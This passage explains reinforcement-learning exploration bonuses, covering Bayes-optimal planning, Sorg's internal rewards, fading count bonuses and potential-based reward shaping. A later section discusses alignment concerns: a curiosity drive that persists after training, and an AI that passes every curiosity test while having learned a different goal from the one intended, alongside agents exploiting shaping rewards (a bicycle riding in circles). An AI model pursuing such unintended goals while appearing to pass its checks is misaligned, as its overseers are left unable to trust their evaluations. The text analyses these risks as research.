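A bonus that shrinks by itself is an advantage only if the agent's need for it shrinks too. In most theory, that need comes from the agent's limits. For example, an agent may be unable to account for its own future learning when it plans, or to remember where it has already looked, and the bonus partly compensates. Training or a better design can remove some of these limits, but others are permanent.

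### When knowledge is part of the state

In an ordinary decision problem, the state describes only the environment. In a *Bayes-adaptive decision process*, it also includes what the agent has observed, so an agent standing outside a closed door is in a different state if it has already looked behind it. Lidayan and colleagues write this state as (s, h), where s is the physical situation and h is the full history of states, actions and rewards.

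The agent starts with a *prior*, which gives a probability to each environment it might be in, and updates these probabilities as it observes more. To work out how likely an action is to lead to a particular next pair of state and probabilities, it averages over the environments, weighted by their current probabilities. It averages rewards in the same way. The process built from these averages is fully known even though the environment is not, and learning is a move from one pair to another. A Bayes-optimal agent follows the best policy for this process.

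Lidayan and colleagues give a numerical example of the caterpillar's choice between its weed and the unexplored bush. Eating the weed gives a reward of 21 per step, and crawling between the plants subtracts 5. The bush gives 150 per step with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. With γ = 0.95, one unit of reward at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so staying on the weed is worth 21 × 20 = 420.

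If the caterpillar crawls to the bush and takes a bite, it may find food and stay, which is worth 150 × 20 = 3,000. Otherwise it gets nothing from the bite and crawls back, which is worth −5 × 0.95 + 420 × 0.95² = 374. The value on arrival is therefore

0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 374 = 637,

and the value of setting out is −5 + 0.95 × 637 = 600. That is more than 420, so the caterpillar goes.

It needs no bonus to make this choice, because the 600 already accounts for the caterpillar acting differently after good news and bad. The best plan already comes out ahead, so a bonus that put a different plan ahead would make the choice worse.

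"Best" here means best on average, given the prior. A caterpillar that wrongly gave the rich bush a 1% chance would value the trip at 376 and stay where it was, even if it planned perfectly. A bonus could then improve its results. Even with the right prior, a Bayes-optimal agent may never find the best policy for its environment, because it explores only when it expects exploring to increase its total reward.

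### Value of information and value of opportunity

Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a combined state into two parts. The *value of opportunity* is what the physical situation would be worth to an agent that knew only the prior. The *value of information* is what the agent's observations add to that:

V(s, h) = V(s, h₀) + [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)]

where h₀ is the history at the start, before the agent has learned anything. The table applies the split to a caterpillar sitting on the weed.

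| What it knows about the bush | Total value | Value of opportunity | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prior | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| The bush is rich | 2,845 | 600 | 2,245 |
| The bush is bare | 420 | 600 | −180 |

Bad news has a negative value by this definition, because the caterpillar can no longer hope for a rich bush. Looking still makes sense, because averaged over good and bad news, knowing about the bush is worth 0.1 × 2,245 − 0.9 × 180 = 62 more than not knowing. Bonuses based on visit counts, squared prediction errors or information gain are never negative, so at best they track this average rather than the value of a particular piece of news.

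The split also helps sort rewards by what they are a proxy for. Visit counts and prediction error stand in for the value of information. A reward for getting closer to a goal in plain view stands in for the value of opportunity, since the agent learns nothing on the way. Lidayan and colleagues treat empowerment as a mixture of the two. It equals the uncertainty about the agent's actions minus the uncertainty about them that remains once the outcome is known. The first term favours varied actions, and subtracting the second discourages the agent from being where its actions have no predictable effect. This would explain why agents in Mohamed and Rezende's experiments avoided predators and built barriers against lava, even if that confined them to a tiny corner.

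### What ordinary agents leave out

Most reinforcement learning programs plan as if their current beliefs will never change. Lidayan and colleagues call such an agent *certainty-equivalent*. A certainty-equivalent caterpillar treats the bush, which may be rich or bare, as if it were worth the average of 15 per bite, then looks for the best fixed plan. Moving to the bush for good is worth −5 + 0.95 × 15 × 20 = 280. Staying on the weed is worth 420, so the caterpillar stays and never finds out whether the bush is rich or bare.

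If this caterpillar started on the bush, it would value a bite there at 389 (the paper's figure of 369 is an arithmetic error). The true value is 637. The caterpillar underestimates it because it assumes it will return to the weed whatever it finds, when it would stay if it found food.

Even a permanent bonus can correct this. Suppose the designer adds b to the reward for every bite of the bush. The plan of moving there for good is now worth 280 + 19b, so the caterpillar goes if b is above 7.4. If the bush is bare, staying is worth 20b and going back is worth 394, so the caterpillar leaves if b is below 19.7. Any bonus between 7.4 and 19.7 therefore gives the same behaviour as perfect planning. A smaller bonus changes nothing, and a larger one keeps the caterpillar on a bare bush forever. But the designer has to know the rewards and the odds to work out this range, and would then have little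 need for the agent to explore.

*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) uses this reasoning to derive a bonus. To avoid the computation that Bayes-optimal planning requires, the agent plans in a single average environment, much as the certainty-equivalent caterpillar does. It also receives a bonus based on the variance of its beliefs, which is large where the possible environments differ. As the agent learns, the variance shrinks and so does the bonus.

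### Six kinds of agent

Designers usually train an agent on the task reward, the same reward they use to judge it. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) let the designer choose any *internal reward* for the agent to maximise, but still judged the agent by the task reward. Their framework has six kinds of agent.

| What the agent maximises | The designer's usual settings | The best settings within the designer's limits | The best settings with no limits |
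|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | A | B | C |
| The best internal reward | D | E | F |

An agent's settings are everything about it except its reward, such as its learning rate or how far ahead it plans. If the agent has no limits, the designer can choose any rule for turning a history into an action.

Part of the ranking follows from the definitions. Adding options can't make the best one worse, so B does at least as well as A, and C at least as well as B. E does at least as well as B because the task reward is one of the internal rewards available. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that E does strictly better than B in many environments, which would let a designer recover some of the performance lost to the agent's limits by changing its reward.

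They also conjectured that an unlimited agent gains nothing from a different reward. (They state this as a tie between E and F, but their reason, that an unlimited agent can already maximise task reward, fits a tie between C and F.) Sorg later compared C with F and stated the tie as fact. It is true almost by definition, since the set of all possible rules includes the one that collects the most task reward. Sorg and colleagues inferred that internal rewards can help less as the set of available agents widens.

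Their experiments compare A with D, because searching for the best settings as well as the best reward would take too long.

### Three corridors and a worm

In the main test, a simulated bird lives on a 3 by 3 grid that walls divide into three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The task reward is 1 per worm. The bird sees the whole grid, learns what its actions do by counting their results, and plans d steps ahead. If the worm is more than d steps away, every action looks equally good and the bird moves at random.

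The internal reward adds a second term to the reward for eating:

1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. An action it took on the previous step earns 0, one it took ten steps ago earns 0.9, and one it took a hundred steps ago earns 0.99. Unlike a visit count, this measure recovers when the bird leaves an action alone, so the reward never fades over training. For each planning depth, Sorg and colleagues searched for the weights on the two terms that led to the most worms, then tested the result over 200,000 steps.

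The extra reward made no difference at planning depth 0, because a bird that doesn't plan can't act on any reward. It also made no difference at depth 8 or more, because eight steps are enough to reach a worm from anywhere and the bird already behaved perfectly without it. It helped a great deal at the depths in between. At some of them, a bird with the extra reward did as well as one that planned two steps further without it.

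In the next test, the bird could plan any distance ahead but couldn't see the worm unless it was standing on it.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Task reward only | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

With task reward alone, the bird did far worse than random action. Its model had no memory of which corridors it had checked since its last meal, so the bird kept expecting food where it had found some before and tended to get stuck checking the same place. With the extra reward, it toured the corridors. That reward needed almost seven times the weight of the reward for eating to outweigh the bird's false expectation of food nearby. The unbounded agent remembers which corridors it has checked and plans accordingly, so it tours them better without any extra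 reward.

Curiosity isn't always the right correction. In a third test, the middle of the grid was a dark room of two cells that the bird's location sensor couldn't tell apart. With task reward alone, the bird kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The best internal reward penalised places where the bird's model was consistently wrong, which is close to the opposite of a prediction-error bonus. The penalty averages errors before squaring them, so random slips in the bird's movement largely cancel out and only systematic mistakes count. With this penalty, the bird took the long way round, and its worms per step rose from 0.0138 to 0.0895, compared with 0.0903 for the best agent that avoids the room.

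That reward also included a small bonus for actions the bird had rarely tried. Without it, a bird that avoids whatever it can't predict would have no reason to start learning, because at first it can't predict anything. The bonus shrinks with experience, while the penalty lasts as long as the bird's model stays wrong. Rounded versions of the same weights also worked well in a different grid where a fan blew the bird backwards, which suggests the weights suited the bird's limits more than the details of one map.

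### Whether the need ends as agents improve

In the corridor results, the gain from the extra reward rose from nothing as planning depth increased, peaked at an intermediate depth and fell back to nothing. Making a very weak agent more capable can therefore increase its need for a bonus, so the results only partly support withdrawing bonuses as agents become more capable.

Agents can also be limited in different ways. The bird that couldn't see the worm had no limit on planning depth, but it still needed the extra reward because it had no suitable memory. Time can be a limit too. In another of Sorg's experiments, an agent could eat worms for a reward of 0.04 each or learn to use them as bait for fish worth 1 each. For lifetimes of up to 25,000 steps, the best internal reward led the agent to eat worms. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, it led the agent to fish, which took about 12,000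 steps to learn. Whether an agent still needs a bonus therefore depends on whether it still has the particular limit that the bonus compensates for.

The evidence also comes from comparing agents of different designs, not from following one agent as it improves. The corridor bird's planning depth stayed short throughout, so the reward that helped it was permanent. In training, at least one of an agent's limits shrinks, its ignorance of its environment, and a fading bonus suits that limit. Sorg and colleagues also chose a new reward for every depth. They didn't test what happens when a designer improves the agent and keeps the old bonus, which is probably the more common mistake. At depth 8, an old bonus couldn't have helped and might have made the bird visit corridors it could see were empty.

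These results all come from very small worlds, with rewards that the researchers found by running the agent repeatedly. They are good evidence that a bonus can offset an agent's limits, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a modern system.

### Worlds that change

If the environment can change, what an agent has learned can go out of date. In the two-arm game, where the known arm pays 0.5 per pull, suppose the agent has just found that the other arm pays nothing, but that at each step this arm has a 0.1% chance of starting to pay 1 on every pull. With 100 pulls left, testing it again immediately loses 0.45 on average. If the agent has instead left it alone for 100 pulls and still has 100 to go, there is a 9.5% chance that the arm has started paying, and testing it gains 4.3 on average. A bonus based on visit counts is the same in both cases, because the agent hasn't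 pulled the arm in the meantime.

Richard Sutton's Dyna-Q+, from 1990, addresses this with a bonus of κ√τ, where τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried the action and κ is a small constant. With κ = 0.01, the bonus is 0.1 after 100 steps without trying the action and 1 after 10,000. The bonus has no upper limit, so every action the agent has stopped trying eventually becomes worth trying again, which resets its bonus to zero. The corridor bird's reward works in a similar way but hardly grows after the first hundred steps, so it is almost the same for an action last tried 100 steps ago as for one last tried 10,000 steps ago.

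In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested a more extreme change. Their agent lived for 20,000 steps on a 6 by 6 grid with two boxes. For the first 10,000 steps the boxes were empty. After that, a closed box always contained food, which escaped unless the agent opened the box and ate on the next step. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions and kept the one that led the agent to eat the most food over its lifetime.

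The winning reward gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise, which made opening boxes relatively attractive even when they were empty. By the time food appeared, the agent had already learned where the boxes were and how to open them, and it collected more food than an agent with the best reward based on eating alone. Some other rewards made agents so interested in the boxes that they kept both open even more of the time but neglected to eat.

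Singh and colleagues argue that a reward whose influence disappears with learning would often fail here. If it faded before step 10,000, the agent might stop opening boxes just before the habit became useful. A lasting bonus avoids this problem, but the researchers selected theirs by its results over whole lifetimes, so their choice already took the later arrival of food into account. A designer who doesn't know what will become useful can't choose a reward as well.

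A changing world doesn't by itself make a bonus necessary. Sorg describes Sutton's reward as a remedy for an agent that otherwise assumes its environment stays the same. The bonus lasts because it corrects for a mistaken assumption that the agent never revises. An agent whose prior allowed for change would recheck the dead arm whenever that was worth doing, without a bonus.

The broadest argument for permanent bonuses is that agents will always make such mistakes. According to the *big world hypothesis*, the environments that matter are far larger than any agent in them, so no agent can model them exactly. Sorg made much the same point about the real world in 2011. If so, a real agent never reaches the equivalent of depth 8, where extra reward stops helping.

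This is a good reason to expect that some correction will always be useful, but a weaker reason to keep any particular bonus, because a world too large to learn also contains endless useless novelty. For example, the bird could never model the dark room, and the reward that helped was one that kept the bird away from it.

### Learning to explore from task reward alone

A designer can also try to remove the limit through training. In *meta-learning*, an outer training process adjusts an agent over many different tasks, and the agent has to learn each new task while performing it. If exploring early in a task increases reward later in that task, the outer process strengthens exploration as it would any other behaviour that increases reward.

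Lidayan and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind. Each task had two arms, in random order. One gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the agent had ten pulls. The agent was a neural network with memory, and its inputs were its last pull, the result and the number of pulls left. In one condition, the outer process received only the task reward.

A single pull is almost enough to identify the good arm in this game. If the pull gives a reward, that arm is the good one with probability 0.9. If it doesn't, the other arm is the good one with the same probability. The untrained network switched between arms too much, and during training it gradually learned to commit to one sooner. The agent therefore learned *how much* to explore from task reward alone, and in this case it learned to explore less. A fixed bonus for trying both arms would have worked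 against that.

Gwern's essay *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* goes much further, arguing that curiosity emerges from training where it increases reward, but not where it has no use. For curiosity to emerge, the environment has to be new enough that the agent can't simply memorise a solution, but not so unpredictable that it can't learn. The agent also needs a memory and enough time to benefit from what it finds. An agent trained this way may look curious, but it doesn't value information for its own sake and will ignore whatever doesn't help.

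The essay also lists ways for artificial agents to avoid the problem. Copies of an agent can pool their experience, and they can learn from records of what humans have tried. A population can explore without any curious members if each copy commits to a different guess about the world and the others learn from the results. The essay supports these ideas with arguments rather than experiments, though it cites robots that trained in varied simulations and then adapted to real bodies within seconds.

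The outer process has to find exploring strategies before it can strengthen them. That was easy in the two-arm experiment, because even random pulls are rewarded half the time. In Osband and colleagues' boat problem with N = 50, a randomly initialised agent would almost never reach the chest in any task, so the outer process would have almost no successful exploration to strengthen. In such cases, meta-learning moves the exploration problem to the outer process. In another condition, Lidayan and colleagues gave their outer process an extra reward that provably leaves the best strategy unchanged, and the process learned faster.

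### When a curiosity drive outlasts its use

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, worry about a bonus that works but whose effects nobody removes. A newsletter summary of Steven Byrnes's *My AGI threat model* gives curiosity rewards as a likely example of something designers add to the reward to make an agent more capable. Each addition widens the gap between what the reward measures and what people want. A curious agent may learn faster but may also choose interesting outcomes over good ones.

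Nate Soares's essay *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* argues that a capable agent can act curious without any drive to be curious. The agent has to notice when it is surprised and investigate until it understands, because it needs the knowledge to reach its goals. Similarly, a robot that has to fetch coffee can avoid traffic without fearing death. The Bayes-optimal caterpillar also has no drive to be curious, since it visits the bush only for the food.

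A commenter on the essay accepted that a very intelligent agent could plan its way to curious behaviour, but asked how it would become that intelligent. Curiosity drives help agents learn effectively from free play, so the commenter expected designers to build them in. The two positions are compatible if the drive is temporary. Sorg gives the example of a chess program that earns extra reward for taking the opponent's queen. The reward helps a program that can't search as far as checkmate, but one that can will take the queen only when that helps it win. On this view, designers could switch off a curiosity bonus once the agent understands how information is useful.

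After the bonus is switched off, an agent's behaviour depends on how it stores what it has learned. The corridor bird replans at every step from its current reward, so its tours would end as soon as the extra reward did. An agent with stored values changes more slowly. Suppose it has been watching a lamp for a bonus of 1 per step, with γ = 0.99, so that its stored value for watching is 100. It could leave through a one-way door for something it values at 49.5. If it uses Q-learning, a common method, with a learning rate of 0.1, its stored value for watching falls by only 0.1% per step once the bonus ends, because each update relies mostly on the same inflated value for the next step. Unless it sometimes acts at random, it watches for about 700 more steps before it leaves.

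That is a short time in training, and such habits can fade. They did in Burda and colleagues' runs without task reward, when the bonus for keys and doors wore off. Singh and colleagues also assume that their agent would stop opening boxes if doing so earned no reward, but they didn't test this because they kept each agent's reward function fixed for life.

But both cases depend on further learning. If the designer removes the bonus and ends training at the same time, the agent keeps whatever it last learned. If training continues on task reward alone, it mainly weakens habits that reduce task reward, so the agent may keep investigating things when doing so doesn't interfere with the task.

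A designer also cannot easily tell from good behaviour which kind of curiosity the agent has learned. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* points out that an AI rewarded for curious-seeming acts might pass every test of curiosity while having learned a different notion of it from the one its trainer intended. An agent that wants information for its own sake and one that wants it for the task behave alike wherever information is useful, but they behave differently when there is something new to look at and nothing useful left to learn.

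## Proofs about bonuses that fade or cancel out

A designer may be able to rule out a lasting effect from a bonus in advance, even when the agent's behaviour doesn't show whether there is one. For certain bonuses, researchers have proved that the best policy for the task reward plus the bonus is also the best policy for the task alone, or comes close to it after enough training. Some of these bonuses shrink as the agent gathers data, and others consist of positive and negative rewards that cancel out.

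### How fast a bonus should fade

As the number of times an action has been tried, n, grows, a count-based bonus usually shrinks as 1/√n and information gain roughly as 1/n. The safer rate depends on what the designer wants to guarantee.

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, proved a guarantee for the usual bonus of β/√n, which fades at the slower rate. Their agent plans using this bonus and the average rewards and outcomes it has recorded. With a probability as close to 1 as the designer chooses, the agent's policy is within ε of the best possible on all but a limited number of steps.

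The proof relies on optimism, meaning that β is high enough that the agent is very unlikely ever to underestimate an action's value. If the agent follows a plan that is much worse than it looks, the plan probably leads to actions it has rarely tried. Trying them raises their counts, so with finitely many states and actions the agent can make only a limited number of such mistakes. The mistakes may come late, though, because the agent can take a very long time to reach some part of its environment and only starts learning about that part once it arrives.

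Strehl and Littman's bonus never reaches zero. To make their proof work, they stop each count at a limit m, after which the agent ignores new data about that action and the bonus stays at β/√m. They choose m large enough that the remaining bonus has little effect on the agent's plans. In their experiments, the agent did better with a very large or unlimited m.

Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, studied a bonus that fades at the faster rate, β/(1 + n). They proved that their agent does nearly as well as a Bayes-optimal agent with the same prior at all but a limited number of steps. Their limit on these steps is lower than Strehl and Littman's, but they use a weaker standard, since even a Bayes-optimal agent may never find the best policy for its environment.

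Kolter and Ng also proved that any bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n can leave an agent stuck on the worse of two arms, however large β is. In their example, one arm pays 1 with probability 0.75 and the other always pays a known amount slightly below 0.75. For β = 1, the proof sets that amount at 0.703. After 22 pulls of the uncertain arm, there is a 16% chance that it has paid 14 times or fewer. If it has paid 14 times, its average is 0.64 and its bonus is 1/23, or 0.04, for a score of 0.68. The agent switches to the known arm and never goes back, because the uncertain arm's score changes only when the agent pulls it. A bonus of 1/√22 would have raised the score to 0.85, and the agent would have kept pulling the uncertain arm.

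The table compares the two bonuses, with β = 1, to the typical error (one standard deviation) of the uncertain arm's average.

| Tries | Typical error of the average | Bonus of 1/√n | Bonus of 1/(1 + n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.087 | 0.200 | 0.038 |
| 400 | 0.022 | 0.050 | 0.0025 |
| 10,000 | 0.0043 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

The slower bonus stays at 2.3 times the typical error, so it continues to offset ordinary bad luck, while the faster one soon becomes too small to do so. Raising β to 10 reduces the loss in Kolter and Ng's proof from about 0.05 per pull to 0.005, but doesn't remove the trap.

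The faster-fading bonus can still work better in practice. Kolter and Ng simulated a chain of five states in which each action had a 20% chance of having the opposite effect. They tried many values of the bonus weight β for both bonuses and compared the best results. Over 5,000 steps, the agent with the faster-fading bonus collected more reward. Its best β was 2.5, but their proof requires 72, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the weight that worked best.

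The total of a fading bonus can also grow without limit. With β = 1, the 1/√n bonuses for a single action add up to 18.6 after 100 tries, 199 after 10,000 and 1,999 after a million. The total grows as about 2√n, but the average per try falls from 0.186 to 0.020 and then to 0.002. The agent therefore loses less and less task reward per step to the bonus, even though the bonus never reaches zero. This takes longer in a large environment. If an agent divides a million steps equally among 10,000 state-action pairs, it tries each only 100 times, and the average bonus is still 0.186.

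### Exploring first and planning afterwards

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, gave exploration a definite end. Their agent first gathers data without any task reward. The designer then supplies the reward, and the agent works out a policy from the stored data without acting again. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each state and each time step in the episode, the agent trains on a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time and 0 otherwise. This gives it a set of policies that between them reach every state worth reaching.
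2. It runs episodes with policies drawn at random from this set and stores what happens.
3. It uses the stored data to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each state.
4. Given a task reward, it plans the best policy for those estimates.

Some states are so hard to reach that the agent can't learn much about them. In one of the paper's examples, even the best action reaches a certain state only one time in a million. The agent can ignore such a state, since it hardly affects the average reward of any policy.

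The number of episodes needed depends on the number of states and actions, the length of an episode and the accuracy the designer wants. After that many episodes, the data are, with high probability, good enough for any number of task rewards, including ones the designer thinks of later. But Jin and colleagues proved that the number of episodes has to grow with the square of the number of states, rather than in proportion to it, as with a known reward. Other things being equal, an environment with 100 states takes roughly 100 times as many episodes when the agent doesn't know the reward.

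A bonus can guide the first step, in which the agent gathers data. In *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020), the agent's only reward during this step is a measure of its own uncertainty. A bonus that fades faster is useful here. According to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Ménard and colleagues used a bonus of 1/n instead of 1/√n and needed fewer episodes than an earlier method, by a factor equal to the length of an episode. Kolter and Ng's trap doesn't arise, because there is no task reward to lead the agent to a safe arm.

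The bonus can affect the final policy only through the data, as with a separate exploring policy. But the guarantee of Jin and colleagues requires a finite number of states, and the number of episodes required grows with the number of states, so the guarantee is of little use for an agent that sees through a camera.

### Payments that cancel out

A designer can also make a bonus harmless by later subtracting the reward it added. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describes a simulated bicycle that earned extra reward for riding towards a goal but lost none for turning away. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on every approach.

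Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to prevent this. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), which papers call a *potential*, and pays the agent for the change in score:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. If γ = 1 and the score is the bicycle's closeness to the goal, riding one metre closer earns 1 and riding one metre away costs 1, so a circle earns nothing.

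The same holds with discounting. Write Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃ for the scores of four successive states. The discounted total of the three payments between them is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

In the discounted sum of the bonuses, each middle score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last scores remain. If the scores are 2, 5, 3 and 4 and γ = 0.9, the bonuses are 2.5, −2.3 and 0.6. Their discounted sum is 0.916, which equals 0.729 × 4 − 2.

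If the task never ends, the last term shrinks to zero, since γ^N goes to zero as the number of steps N grows. That leaves −Φ₀, where Φ₀ is the score of the starting state, which the agent can't change. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that for any extra reward without this form, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy.

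Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains how such a bonus can help. An agent that receives the bonus updates its estimates exactly as an agent without it would if its initial estimates had been higher by Φ. The bonus acts as a first guess about which states are good, which experience then corrects. A good guess speeds up learning and a bad one slows it down, but neither changes which policy is best.

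When episodes do end, the last term, γ^NΦ(s_N), doesn't vanish, so an agent could gain by finishing in a state with a high score. The usual remedy is to set the score to zero at the end of every episode, whatever state the agent is in.

### Cancelling a bonus that depends on history

Ng and colleagues' score depends only on the current state, but a visit count or an RND error also depends on everything the agent has seen in training. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to such bonuses. The agent receives the bonus as usual until the last step of an episode, when the method subtracts all of it. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent receives bonuses of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 before the fourth and last step. Discounted to the start of the episode, these add up to 1 + 0.45 + 0.2025 = 1.6525. On the last step the agent gets −1.6525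 / 0.9³ ≈ −2.27, which discounts to −1.6525, so the total is zero.

The proof assumes that a bonus doesn't depend on actions the agent hasn't taken yet. This holds for RND and for the prediction error used by Pathak and colleagues, but not for empowerment, which partly measures what the agent could do next.

Forbes and colleagues consider the late deduction an advantage because an agent needs a long time to connect it with the bonuses from earlier in the episode, and until then the bonuses still guide the agent. But the deduction can also mislead the agent, which may learn that places it reaches late in an episode are bad and places near the start are good. This is often the opposite of what an exploring agent should learn. To correct this, they subtract the average bonus from each bonus, so that neither the adjusted bonuses nor the final deduction is consistently positive or negative.

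They tested both versions on an 8 by 8 grid in which an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The bonus was β/n, where n counted visits to a position in the current episode only. The table gives the results for two bonus weights, which were tested with different discounts (γ = 0.99 for the smaller weight and 0.995 for the larger).

| Bonus | β = 0.005: training steps until reliable | Steps to the goal | β = 0.025: training steps until reliable | Steps to the goal |
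|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 million | 35.9 | Never | – |
| Ordinary | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Cancelled at the end | 2.29 million | 37.1 | Never | – |
| Cancelled, with the average subtracted | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |

With the larger weight, the agent learned almost five times as fast with the corrected version as with the ordinary bonus, and it found shorter routes. The uncorrected version had the same guarantee, but the agent never learned the task with it. With the smaller weight, the agent learned fastest with the ordinary bonus. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in an easier task the agent may learn that the bonuses are worthless before it solves the task.

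In another test, a simple agent had to walk along a cliff to a goal. It never reached the goal with an ordinary RND bonus because it kept exploring, but with the corrected bonus it did as well as an agent with no bonus. On a cliff about 50 squares long, no agent learned a stable policy in the time available, though the one with the corrected bonus collected more reward than the one with no bonus.

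### A score that never falls

Lidayan and colleagues object that subtracting the whole bonus at the end of an episode treats information as worthless from then on. But an agent that finds a hidden door in one episode can use it in all later ones.

The objection is fair as a point about learning, but it doesn't affect the proof. The proof compares policies by the reward they collect within one episode, and new information doesn't help a policy that will never change again. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave up on cancelling the bonus at the end of the episode because this method worked badly in long episodes, not because of this objection.

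Lidayan and colleagues let the score carry over from one episode to the next. It can depend on the agent's whole history h, and the bonus is again the discounted change in score. Over an episode of N steps, the payments add up to

γ^NΦ(history at the end) − Φ(history at the start)

The history at the start of an episode is the same whichever policy the agent chooses, so only the final score can favour one policy over another. Lidayan and colleagues require that the score never decreases and has an upper limit, so it must eventually almost stop rising. From then on, a policy can gain almost nothing from the bonus, so the best policy for the combined reward is nearly the best for the task.

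For example, suppose an agent in a building with 100 rooms is scored by the number of different rooms it has ever entered. Once it has entered 97, no policy can raise the score by more than 3, however many episodes follow.

The condition that the score never falls is essential. If the score were the latest prediction error, it would rise when the agent looked at a noisy TV and fall when it looked away. The agent could then raise its total by ending every episode in front of the TV.

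The theorem puts no limit on how long the score takes to almost stop rising, so the agent may find the last three rooms after ten episodes or after ten million. The theorem also applies only to an agent that finds the best policy for the combined reward, which many programs don't. If the environment changes, a score that never falls can't reward the agent for relearning what it once knew. For example, an agent whose highest accuracy so far is 90% gets no bonus for climbing back from 60% to 90% after a change.

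The proof also requires all episodes to have the same length. Otherwise an agent could change the discounted final score by ending an episode early. To correct for this, the designer can add the bonuses from the missing steps when the episode ends.

### Levers, a car and two slot machines

Lidayan and colleagues tested their method in three small environments. In each, they compared it with a bonus that led agents away from the task.

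One environment had 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, worth 10. The score was the number of different levers tried so far, and the discount factor γ was 0.9. Trying a new lever raises the score by 1, which gives the agent 0.9 at once and lowers every later bonus by 0.1. After discounting, those reductions add up to 0.9 and cancel the initial gain. They are the same whichever lever the agent pulls next, so they don't draw it away from the rewarding one. Agents with this bonus tried more levers than agents without one and still settled on the right lever.

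Other agents received a bonus for variety, equal to ten times the *entropy* of their last ten pulls. Entropy is zero if all ten pulls are of the same lever and highest if all ten are of different levers. These agents found the right lever but kept leaving it, which made sense given their reward. With natural logarithms, an agent that cycles through ten different levers, including the right one, gets an average task reward of 1 and a bonus of 23 per step. An agent that always pulls the right lever gets a task reward of 10 and no bonus.

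The next environment was Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to leave a valley. To build up speed, it must first drive up the opposite slope. Each step costs 1, and an episode ends at the goal or after 200 steps. The researchers compared three bonuses based on the car's distance from the lowest point:

| Bonus | What happened |
|---|---|
| The distance itself, at every step | The car went further early in training, then learned to avoid the goal |
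| The discounted change in distance | The best policy stayed the same, but the agent learned no faster |
| The discounted change in the greatest distance so far | The car learned to reach the goal sooner and didn't avoid it |

The distance bonus had a weight of 4, so at any distance above 0.25 it exceeded the penalty for a step. Reaching the goal would have ended the episode and stopped this net gain. Lidayan and colleagues think the change in distance failed for a different reason: the car has to roll back to gain speed, and each time it did, it lost the bonus it had just earned. The greatest distance reached so far doesn't fall when the car rolls back.

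Because the car sometimes broke its record by luck, the researchers smoothed the score. If the record was 0.4 and the car reached 0.6, the score rose only to 0.5, and each further step at 0.6 closed half the remaining gap. So the agent earned the full amount only once it could get that far repeatedly.

The third test used the meta-learning game with ten pulls of two arms, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. To discourage needless switching, the researchers gave the outer process an ordinary bonus of 1 each time its agent pulled the "first winner", the first arm to have given a reward. If an agent tries both arms equally often, the first winner is the poor arm one time in ten. Each pull of that arm then yields an average of 0.1 plus the bonus of 1, while the good arm yields 0.9. The outer process settled on agents that stayed with the first winner whatever happened next,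 and they never reached the best possible results.

When the score was instead the number of such pulls, with the final score set to zero, the bonuses cancelled out over the ten pulls. The outer process learned faster than without a bonus and still reached the best strategy. The score doesn't need to have a limit or keep rising here, because every agent starts its ten pulls with the same empty history. Lidayan and colleagues proved that in this setting a bonus derived from any history-based score leaves the best learning strategy unchanged, and that no other form of bonus can guarantee this in every environment.

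These tests confirm that the method resists exploitation where the theory predicts. They are weaker evidence of how well it would explore a large environment, because the researchers knew what counted as progress in each case and could choose a score to match.

### A safe form of prediction error

Prediction error is harder to convert because it goes up and down. Lidayan and colleagues split it into two scores. The first measures how unfamiliar the current state looks, using a prediction model that stays fixed during each episode. This score depends only on the state, so Ng and colleagues' proof covers it. The second is the highest accuracy the agent's model of the environment has reached so far on a fixed set of examples, smoothed like the car's record. This score can't fall or exceed perfect accuracy.

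Neither score gives the agent a reason to watch a noisy TV indefinitely. One rewards the agent for reaching a screen that looks unfamiliar, but penalizes it for leaving. The other rewards improvement in prediction, and the agent can't keep improving at predicting random noise.

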